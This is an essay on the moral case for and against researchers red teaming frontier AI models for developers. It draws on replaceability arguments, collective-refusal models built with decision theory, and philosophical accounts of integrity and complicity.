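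People's counterfactual impacts can add up to more than what they achieved together. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins the votes of two out of three judges. Each of those two judges made the whole difference, since the debater would have lost if either had voted the other way. Likewise, a red teamer who finds a flaw and an engineer who repairs it may each be right that the public would have been in danger without their work, but a donor who adds up such claims will overestimate what testing achieves.

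Parfit also rejected the assumption that an act's effects on people can make it wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit held that each acts wrongly because together they kill him. Tiefensee, in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, also looks for a way to hold people responsible when there are more causes than were needed to produce an outcome.

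Other philosophers disagreed about what followed. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson denied that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, had made any mistake here that they should avoid. Eggleston thought they had, but he also thought that Parfit, by saying so, committed himself to the view that merely taking part can matter morally. That view fits badly with Parfit's refusal to assign people shares of the credit.

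Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. On this view, a researcher should ask only what her own choice changes, as in the calculation above.

### Chickens, T-shirts and drops of water

Consequentialists face a problem when many harmless-looking acts can together do great harm, because each person can say that their own act changed nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that people usually can't know this about their own acts, and explains why with the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken.

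Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. If a shopper buys one chicken without knowing how many others will be sold, there is a 1 in 25 chance that total sales, including hers, will be an exact multiple of 25. In that case, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer without her. A 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens gives an expected effect of one chicken, the same as if he had ordered one specially for her. With bigger crates, the chance falls and the effect grows in proportion, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

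Kagan allows an exception for a shopper who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. Hers would be the 67th, and the butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys it. A consequentialist then has no objection to her purchase, unless it encourages others to buy. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who is certain that an equally good tester would take her place, but one who only suspects this still has to take her expected effect seriously.

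But the expected effect of one act may be far below the average effect of all such acts. Budolfson (2018) shows this in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* with the example of a man who sells paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to add one T-shirt to production on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000, but the actual chance is almost zero.

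Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack, such as meat that goes out of date on the shelf and ends up as dog food. Even small buffers absorb one person's choice if they are reliable. He concludes that expected consequences can't explain why such purchases seem wrong, so consequentialism has a problem that Kagan hasn't solved. He doesn't infer from this that people may buy what they like.

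Whether Kagan or Budolfson is a better guide for a red teamer depends on how much slack her developer has. OpenAI could easily have done without any one of the more than 50 experts who tested GPT-4. But if one of its four embedded assessors had refused, the company would have had to find someone with similar skills and standing, or go without.

Some harms and benefits don't seem to have any tipping point. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) discusses a case of Parfit's in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply all the men. Each pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, and no man could feel the difference, but together the pints would end the men's suffering.

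Kagan denies that such cases are possible. In his example, a torture machine has a thousand switches, each of which supposedly increases the current too little for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim says he isn't in pain. If each step felt the same as the one before, he would have to say the same with all thousand on, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and anyone who flips a switch might be flipping that one. Budolfson notes that Nefsky has disputed such attempts to find a threshold in every case.

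Nefsky's own view is that an act can help without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she distinguishes contributions that make progress towards a result from superfluous ones. A pint of water in the cart can be part of what relieves the men, even if they would have felt the same without it. Similarly, a tester's report may help convince a regulator even if the other reports would have been enough. But the tester's name may help reassure the regulator in the same way, so this view gives weight to the harm as well as the good.

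Nefsky also criticises attempts to solve the problem by appealing only to what an act expresses. If the point of giving water were to show concern for the thirsty men, a person could keep her pint and hold up a supportive banner instead. The same objection can be made to a researcher who expects her refusal to change nothing but sees refusing as a way to register her opposition. She could publish an article against the company and still do the tests, if her contract allowed it.

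The philosophers often agree about a case but disagree about the reasons. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore tiny harms to large numbers of people, but she found all three of his main arguments for this highly questionable.

### MacAskill's petrochemical engineer

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applies this question to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who saves nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. MacAskill thinks she may do more good by taking a lucrative job and donating much of her pay, because the person who would otherwise have that job probably wouldn't give the money away.

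He extends this to some jobs that many people consider unethical. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she takes a job that someone else would have taken. She has no reason to expect to cause more emissions than that person would, and she may cause fewer because she cares about the climate. The people harmed by the emissions are then no worse off because of her, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

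MacAskill is more careful when taking a job changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from her replacement and may harm different people. He thinks taking the job can still be preferable if she does less harm overall than her replacement would, or if her donations do far more good than her trading does harm. He won't defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even for the sake of donations.

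One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who condemns all work for immoral organisations has to explain why people admire what Schindler did.

This argument doesn't apply directly to a red teamer. Sophie's donations depend on her, but most of the harm from her job would happen without her. A red teamer does good and harm through the same work, so a replacement would do some of each. To make a similar case, she has to show that she would find flaws the replacement would miss, or publish something the replacement would keep quiet about. She also can't reduce the harm by working badly, as Schindler did, because a careless test would still give the developer an endorsement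 without benefiting the public.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In 2015, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes made replaceability look too simple. Early on, it had occasionally suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because it feared it had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

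It still said that a person's true impact is usually smaller than it looks, but that nobody knows by how much. If the true figure is half, someone in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. Employers often struggle to hire, so a job that someone turns down may stay unfilled or go to a much weaker candidate. It also gave a reason that doesn't depend on consequences, which is that shooting someone is wrong even if a hit man is about to shoot them anyway.

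80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) considers the argument that taking a slightly harmful job at an AI company makes no real difference because so many people apply, and concludes that the argument "isn't that strong". Someone who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so each recruit lets them do more.

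The guide says some jobs in safety research, security and governance may be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even at a company that makes things more dangerous overall. It recommends avoiding most other roles unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It also lists METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes as alternatives to working for a developer, but those groups red team for developers too, so a researcher who joins one may still have to decide whether to help developers.

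The guide also quotes an expert who defended temporarily taking a job that advances AI capabilities as a way to learn skills for safety work. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, and the expert reasoned that one more would add only 1/6,000 to that number. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't rule them out.

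A fraction that small doesn't by itself show that the harm is negligible. If the work of all 6,000 were expected to cause a million deaths, a 1/6,000 share would be about 167 deaths. The expert's argument depends on the much larger benefits he or she expected for safety, and on the belief that speeding up AI at that time did little harm. A red teamer who thinks her contribution is negligible should likewise consider how much harm the whole effort could do.

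### When "someone else would" excuses too much

Critics can object that almost anyone could use this argument to justify almost anything. If ten people are willing to do a harmful job, each can point to the other nine, and by this reasoning nobody is to blame. The formula above seems to lead to the same mistake. Suppose the researcher is certain that someone else would take the job if she declined, and that person would find 70% as many flaws. By the formula, she adds 0.3*B* of good and no harm, so she should accept even if *H* is a thousand times greater than *B*.

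Part of the answer is that she is hardly ever certain someone else would do the work. If she thinks there is a 99% chance that someone would replace her, she adds about 0.31*B* of good and 0.01*H* of harm by taking part, so she should refuse if *H* is more than about 31 times *B*. If *H* is a thousand times *B*, the harm she adds is about 32 times the good. A person whose work might contribute to a catastrophe therefore needs to be extremely sure that someone would replace her before she can ignore the harm.

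The best reply is that replaceability affects how much difference a person makes but doesn't by itself justify taking part. To justify herself, she has to show that her taking part makes things better, and if she discounts the harm she does because someone else would do it, she has to discount the good too. A hit man who shoots first can't show that he makes things better, because his victim dies either way. Some people would still refuse a wrongful job that they could do less harmfully than a replacement, like the chemist whom the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined turning down work on chemical weapons. But a red teamer who relies on "someone else would" must at least say what she would do better than that person. If she can't, the flaws she expects to find don't justify taking the job, and she may be accepting it mainly for the fee.

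## What if many researchers face the same choice?

A researcher who asks whether someone else would take her place treats that person's choice as settled, but that person may be asking the same question about her. If every researcher accepts poor terms because someone else would accept them anyway, the developer never has to offer better ones.

### Ten groups and one developer

Suppose ten groups can test a new model, and the developer offers them all the same poor terms, with no right to publish. Each group that tests on these terms still provides a benefit worth 4 units to the public. If at least seven groups refuse, the developer will give in and grant publication rights, worth 100 units to the public. Each time a group refuses, the public loses the 4 units from its testing, whether or not the developer gives in. Assume for now that all ten groups care only about the public good.

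One group's refusal changes the result only if exactly six of the other nine refuse, making it the seventh. The chance of this is the group's pivotal probability. Refusing gives up 4 units for that chance of gaining 100, so a group that considers only its own effect should refuse only if its pivotal probability is above 4%.

If each of the other nine groups refuses with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the probability that exactly six refuse, making the tenth group's choice decisive, is 84*p*⁶(1 − *p*)³. The 84 is the number of ways to choose six groups out of nine.

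| Chance that each other group refuses | Pivotal probability | Expected gain from refusing | Better choice, at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.3 | Test |
| 35% | 4.2% | 4.2 | Refuse, but only just |
| 50% | 16% | 16 | Refuse |
| 67% | 27% | 27 | Refuse |
| 95% | 0.8% | 0.8 | Test |

In the last row, the others will almost certainly win the rights without her, so she does more good by testing while they refuse. In the first row, they will almost certainly fail even with her help.

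The groups can get stuck with all ten testing, which does 40 units of good, even though the total would be 112 if seven refused and three tested. When everyone is testing, a group that refuses alone loses 4 units and gains nothing, so each group is right to keep testing as long as the others do.

### Hofstadter's superrational players

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) argues that people in this kind of trap could reason their way out without talking to each other. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In his version, they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this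 way both defect and get $1 each instead of $3.

Hofstadter replied that if there is a rational answer, it must be the same for everybody. Two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. Rational players in identical positions will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Since they do better if all cooperate than if all defect, the rational choice is to cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

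Suppose that seven of the ten groups reason alike. On Hofstadter's view, all seven will reach the same decision, so each has only two results to compare. Together they gain 100 units for the public if they refuse, but do only 28 units of good if they test. (The other three groups' work adds the same amount either way.) So they should refuse, even though a group that considered only its own chance of being pivotal, and thought each of the others had a 20% chance of refusing, would have tested.

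Refusing is then a correlated choice, meaning one that others who reason in the same way are likely to make too.

### What three decision theories recommend

Philosophers disagree about whether the comparison between 100 and 28 is legitimate, because one group's decision doesn't cause the other six to do anything. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the two standard theories of rational choice and proposes a third. Under all three, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. They differ on what she should imagine changing when she considers a different act.

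Under causal decision theory, she considers what a different act would cause and holds everything else fixed, including the other groups' decisions. The comparison between 100 and 28 is therefore irrelevant to her, and she should use the probability that her own decision is pivotal. If seven causal decision theorists each doubt that the others will decline, all seven will test. Together they will do 28 units of good when they could have done 100, although none of them will have made a mistake by the standards of their theory.

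Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a very similar case. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows causal decision theory, nobody votes, unless they were already convinced that the others would.

Under evidential decision theory, she asks which act would be the best news. Her refusal would be strong evidence that the six groups that reason like her had refused too, so she compares 100 with 28 and refuses.

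Evidential decision theory seems to count too much, though. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because it would be a sign of the lesion, although giving it up can't remove the lesion. Testers could make the same mistake. Suppose all the groups depend on one donor and tend to accept any offer when the donor is short of money. A group might then refuse partly because refusing would be a sign that the donor is still rich and that the other groups will refuse too, even though refusing doesn't make the donor any richer. Some evidential theorists would answer that the group already knows its finances, so its choice gives it no more evidence about them.

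Under functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she treats her decision as the output of a procedure that others may also be running, and asks which output would have the best results. If the other six groups are running the same procedure, they will get the same output, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. In that case she compares 100 with 28 and refuses. But a statistical correlation alone isn't enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. She may therefore count groups that decide by the same reasoning as hers, but not groups that merely share her donor.

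In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend functional decision theory. They think evidential theorists give weight to correlations that should be irrelevant to a decision, while causal theorists dismiss some that are relevant.

Most academic decision theorists haven't adopted the functional theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. A causal theorist can agree that it's good to belong to a field whose members refuse bad terms, and still say that a group which expects the others to accept gains nothing by refusing today. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output. Applying the theory to testers is harder still,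 because nobody can write down the procedure by which a nonprofit's director and board decide whether to sign a contract.

The dispute matters less for the ten groups than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a causal decision theorist defects even if she is certain that the other player will cooperate. In the ten-group example, she refuses if she thinks it likely enough that exactly six others will refuse. She needs reassurance about the others, which they may be able to give her without first agreeing on a theory of rational choice.

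### How alike are researchers?

Hofstadter tested his idea on twenty friends. Each chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a game with each of the other nineteen. They would get $57 each if all cooperated and $19 each if all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

The six mostly had other reasons for cooperating than Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. A married couple made opposite choices. Two friends picked at random had about a 56% chance of having chosen alike, roughly what one would expect if each had independently defected with 70% probability. So there is no sign that one friend's choice revealed anything about another's beyond the group's general tendency. The game was informal and the stakes were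 small, but the result is discouraging for a theory that relies on intelligent people reaching the same answer.

One of the friends, Scott Buresh, did assume that the others thought as he did. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and correctly predicted that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more against such a group by defecting, so he defected. So people can be similar enough to predict one another without treating their choices as linked.

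AI evaluators may be more alike than Hofstadter's friends. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen such organisations in the world. But the argument works only if enough of them make this particular decision in a similar way. The table shows what happens if some of the ten groups are certain to decide alike and each of the others has a 20% chance of refusing.

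| Groups that decide alike | Chance of winning the rights if they refuse | Expected gain | Good they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3% | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 26% | 26 | 20 |
| 6 | 59% | 59 | 24 |
| 7 | 100% | 100 | 28 |

Even a convinced functional decision theorist should therefore test on poor terms if she thinks only three other groups decide as she does, but refuse if she thinks four do.

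She will rarely be certain how many others will decide as she does. Suppose she thinks that six others will either all decide as she does or all test regardless, and that the remaining three will test anyway. Refusing is then better even if the chance that the six decide as she does is only a little over 5%, because so much good would follow if they did. Now suppose instead that all seven groups accept the argument for refusing, but each might independently give in, perhaps because its director needs the access. Joint refusal is then worthwhile only if each group is at least about 81% likely to hold firm. At 80%, the chance that all seven hold firm is just 21%.

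Doubts about reliability can also reinforce themselves. Hofstadter describes a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. Those who hold back get $1,000 each if nobody presses, and nothing if anyone does. A player who wants the most money should hold back only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will, which requires each of them to be about 89% likely to hold back. A player who wavers slightly will realise that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", and noted that quick thinkers may panic sooner than slow ones.

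The ten groups are closer to Wolf's players than to prisoners. If exactly seven refused, no group among them that cared about the public would want to switch to testing on bad terms. A group would do so only because it feared that too few others would refuse.

### An agreement that starts at seven signatures

Unlike Hofstadter's friends and Wolf's players, evaluators are allowed to talk to each other. They could sign an agreement to refuse any test without publication rights. The agreement would take effect only when seven of the ten had signed, and until then everyone would keep testing, so nobody would lose anything by signing early.

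A causal decision theorist has good reason to sign. If exactly six others sign, her signature brings the agreement into force, which gains 100 units while the seven groups give up 28, a net gain of 72. If fewer than six others sign, her signature changes nothing. Signing could do harm only if seven others signed without her, because she would then give up 4 units of testing needlessly, but the organisers can prevent this by closing the list at seven. Even if each of the others has only a 20% chance of signing, she can still expect to gain about 0.2 units by signing, whereas she would lose about 3.7 by refusing on her own.

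An agreement with exactly seven members is fragile, however, because the developer can destroy it by offering one of them a special deal. This might tempt groups that also care about their own access, income or prestige. One or two extra members would protect against this, though each would mean a loss of 4 units. The organisers could also keep the names secret until enough groups have signed, so that the developer can't punish the first to sign, and then publish them to make leaving embarrassing. One of Hofstadter's six cooperators had cooperated for much the same reason.

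AI company employees have already used signatures to reassure one another. During a dispute over military uses of AI, staff at Google and OpenAI accused the US Department of War of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A shared list of names would let employees of rival companies see how many others agreed.

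Evaluators have a forum where they could draft an agreement. In its launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce described the forum as a collaborative network of leading independent evaluation organisations and promised a new standard for their work. But adopting a standard evidently doesn't commit a group to refuse poor terms. SecureBio disclosed that its time with Astra fell far short of the AEF-1 standard, but did the test anyway. Disclosing the shortfall lets readers discount the result, but it gives the developer only a weak reason to allow more time.

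Groups that want to go further should see a lawyer first, because competition law can treat a joint refusal to deal as an illegal boycott. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until their fees rose. A demand for publication rights is easier to defend than a demand for money, but it still carries legal risk, especially for firms that sell testing.

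### What can defeat a joint refusal

So far we have assumed that the developer always gives in when seven groups refuse. If it might not, the chance that it gives in must be above 28% for joint refusal by the seven to be better than testing.

The developer might not give in, because it can hire someone else. Consulting firms such as Accenture already do this work and have far more staff than the nonprofits. Suppose the developer replaces the seven groups with a firm that does half as much good. The public then loses only 14 units from the refusal, so the refusal needs only a 14% chance of success. But the chance of success probably falls too, because the developer can still say that outsiders tested the model. The ten groups have much bargaining power only if the public trusts them more than the replacement.

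The developer may also prefer to release the model untested. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Publication rights could lead to a damaging report, so the developer will grant them only if releasing the model without these testers would hurt the developer more. The groups are more likely to succeed if they ask for something that is valuable to the public but does the developer little harm, such as the right to say how much time and access they had.

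Their position improved in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI could not keep their promises about embedded evaluators without a handful of small groups, as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes. If the best-known evaluators all turned down a company that had made such a promise, it would have to explain why.

Flaws that nobody finds during the refusal can also do harm. If the developer doesn't give in and keeps releasing models, the public loses 28 units of testing with each release. If the rights are worth 100 units in total, refusing is still worthwhile after three releases, when the total loss is 84 units, but not after four, when it is 112. The groups could hold out longer if the rights would also improve the tests of every later model. They should decide beforehand when to stop, because after three months of losses they will be tempted to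 think that the developer is about to give in.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies acted together on a similar problem, but without refusing to do anything. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 2 August, 1,324 had signed (Willison, 2026). The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

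They argued that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it. Wolf's players don't have this knowledge about each other.

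Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners. The comparison is right if a company would race ahead even if it were sure its rivals were slowing down. If it races only because it fears being the only one to slow down, it is more like one of Wolf's players, and reliable information about its rivals might be enough to make it slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to punish companies that break an agreement to slow down.

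Signing this letter was very different from refusing to work, because the signatories kept doing their jobs and didn't promise to stop under any conditions. They addressed the government, not their employers, and asked it only to prepare. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised this as clever drafting, because people could sign without believing that development should slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. An employee therefore risked little by signing. If she loses the equivalent of 0.04 units by signing, where she would lose 4 by refusing to work, she needs a pivotal probability of only 0.04% to justify signing.

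Even so, only about 4% of the companies' employees had signed by the first evening, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The count used workforce sizes from LinkedIn, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so many other employees may never have been asked. But the fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google is another reason to doubt that people in similar jobs will make the same choice.

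Employees risk more when they speak without their company's approval. CNBC reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three employees OpenAI fired in October, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. People who are afraid to speak can't find out how many others agree with them, so they can't easily organise a refusal.

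A letter can help prepare for a refusal by showing people who might join how many others share their concern. The July signatories could also have promised to stop some specific work once, say, half of the people doing it had agreed to stop. But the companies would have been very unlikely to endorse that, and many of the executives would probably not have signed.

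## Can taking part be wrong even if it helps?

A researcher may conclude that her red teaming would do more good than harm, and that researchers won't refuse together, but still feel that she shouldn't do it. If she thinks a company is risking everyone's lives, helping it may seem wrong, just as it is wrong to drive a burglar home even if he would have got there without her. Philosophers who take this feeling seriously usually appeal to her integrity or to complicity, which is responsibility for someone else's wrong because one contributed to it.

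### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably do the research faster than George would.

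George could therefore slow the weapons research by joining it, and help his family too. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would say that he should obviously accept. Williams thought this was wrong. He objected that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent others from doing as for what they do themselves. On their view, if the keener chemist develops a deadlier weapon, George is responsible because he could have taken the job.

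A utilitarian can reply that George's distress at the work also counts, but that the benefits outweigh it. Williams thought this reply missed the point. George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong, which makes it different from a physical discomfort like a bad back, and he may have built part of his life around that belief. Williams argued that it is absurd to expect George to set the belief aside whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences. Doing so would cut him off from the convictions he acts on, and so attack his integrity in a literal sense.

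Williams didn't think integrity always wins. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he didn't think this was obvious. He didn't fully explain the difference between the two cases, but he thought it might matter that the villagers are standing in front of Jim.

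A red teamer usually has less moral reluctance to overcome than either man. Jim would have to kill someone and George would have to help develop weapons, whereas she finds out how a model could hurt people so that the company can prevent it. Her position is closest to George's if she has spent years arguing that nobody should build such models and a company now wants her to help prepare one for sale.

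Even then, an appeal to integrity can't settle whether to take part. An engineer who has devoted his life to building AI as fast as possible might be just as appalled at being asked to help delay a release, but that wouldn't show that he should refuse. Williams explains why a person can't treat her deepest convictions as one more item in a sum, but those convictions may still be mistaken. They may also favour taking part, since a researcher whose life's work is preventing AI disasters might betray it more by leaving a dangerous model untested than by helping its developer test it.

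### What makes someone complicit

Complicity depends less on what the researcher has built her life around, but it requires that somebody else is doing wrong. If building frontier AI is acceptable, a tester who helps has nothing to be complicit in. If the companies are wrongly imposing a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, she has to ask how far she is part of that wrong.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on shared intention. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains this view with Kutz's example of a picnic, where one friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese because they both intend to have the picnic. Kutz thinks people who join in a wrong in this way are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make", so on his view it's no defence that someone else would have done the same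 work.

Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory. The US Defense Department funds her work on technology that will probably go into weapons, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, whatever she tells herself.

Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people rationalise so well that they feel no tension. She would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution they work for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. No AI company is comparable to the SS, but testers can usefully ask the same question. A tester who calls herself an independent check on a company is not one if her contract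 lets the company decide what counts as a failure and whom she may tell about it.

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that an accomplice needn't have caused anything. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them. Kutz's main example is the US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda excusing abusive interrogations. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened anyway, but the memoranda gave officials political cover by letting them say their lawyers had approved. Critics of red teaming think outside testers give developers similar cover.

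In *Complicity and causality* (2006), the legal philosopher John Gardner finds this puzzling and asks how a person can be tainted by a wrong that is outside her control. According to Kutz, Gardner answers that accomplices do make a difference, even when they seem not to. The dispute matters most for a tester who finds nothing, because a tester whose fixes go into a model has contributed to it on either view, even if a colleague would have contributed much the same.

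In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor at Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that makes a causal difference or could have made one. It doesn't require a shared intention. People who commit a wrong together are partners, and each is fully responsible for it. Someone who only pardons the wrong afterwards may have contributed nothing.

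In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) set a low threshold for complicity. A person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to a wrong, knows that it is wrong, and knows or ought to know that she is contributing. She needn't want the wrong to succeed. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In their account, if the first three are above zero, she deserves some blame even if she doesn't share the purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of reading notes on the book, lists what affects the size of a contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong, whether it can be reversed, and whether she helped with the planning.

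But the blame is only pro tanto, so other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, a researcher who is complicit in a reckless release has to justify taking part, and she could still be right to help if enough people are safer as a result.

Criminal lawyers similarly disagree about what state of mind makes someone an accomplice. Kutz explains that in Britain it's enough to know that one is helping with a crime, while the dominant American rule requires that the accomplice wants to help it succeed. Neither rule applies to testers, since releasing an AI model isn't a crime. But by analogy, a tester who helps reluctantly would look much more innocent under the American rule than under the British one.

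### Three testers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that it shouldn't, and three people help test it.

One is a contractor whom the company pays to break the model, and her fixes ship with it. On Kutz's view she is in much the same position as Miriam, because there is little point in fixing a product unless people will use it. Lepora and Goodin would also find her complicit, because she knows what the fixes are for, they go straight into the product, and the company can't easily undo its release. She is less to blame because she wants to protect users, and perhaps also because the company could easily have replaced her. A man who drives the burglars for free is still an accomplice, so her fee makes little difference on either account.

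Another tester takes no payment and publishes what she finds. Kutz would have more trouble counting her as a participant in the company's project, because her work would still make sense if the company cancelled the release, and she could even be delighted. Lepora and Goodin might still find a small contribution, since the company learns from her report and can advertise that she tested the model. But unlike the contractor's fixes, her report also gives the public a reason to object to the release.

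The embedded evaluator is the hardest to judge. If she is there to inform the public, she doesn't share the company's aim of releasing the model, but she may become complicit in deceiving the public. Suppose the company redacts the evidence that worried her most, then announces that she had full access. If she lets readers believe that her published report shows what she thinks, she is helping to mislead them. METR's right to publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic therefore has moral as well as practical value, because an evaluator who uses it can avoid taking part in the deception.

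She also knows more than the other two. She may read about incidents that outsiders never hear of, so she can't plead ignorance later. On Lepora and Goodin's account, better access makes her more responsible for anything she goes on to help with. This is uncomfortable for people who have campaigned for deeper access, but it seems right, because someone who has seen the safety logs has less excuse than someone who had four days with a chatbot.

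| Tester | Does she share the aim of releasing the model? | Contribution to the release | Knowledge of the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor whose fixes ship | Probably, on Kutz's view | Direct and hard to reverse | Enough to know what her fixes are for |
| Unpaid evaluator who publishes | Probably not | Small, and her report may count against the release | Limited to what her tests reveal |
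| Embedded evaluator under redaction | No, if she works to inform the public | Potentially large if the company relies on her name | Greatest of the three |

### Is a tester like an auditor?

Many testers would object that a red teamer tries to expose what is dangerous about a model, so she opposes the danger and is no more complicit in it than an auditor is in a fraud he is trying to uncover. This is a good reply in ordinary cases. An auditor has to work closely with the company, and may even take its money, but nobody thinks he is helping to commit the fraud.

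The reply fails if he finds the fraud and signs the accounts anyway. A tester does much the same if she finds a serious flaw, sees the company announce that outside experts found nothing serious, and says nothing. A confidentiality agreement may explain her silence, but she signed it, and she could have first asked for the right to correct false statements about her work.

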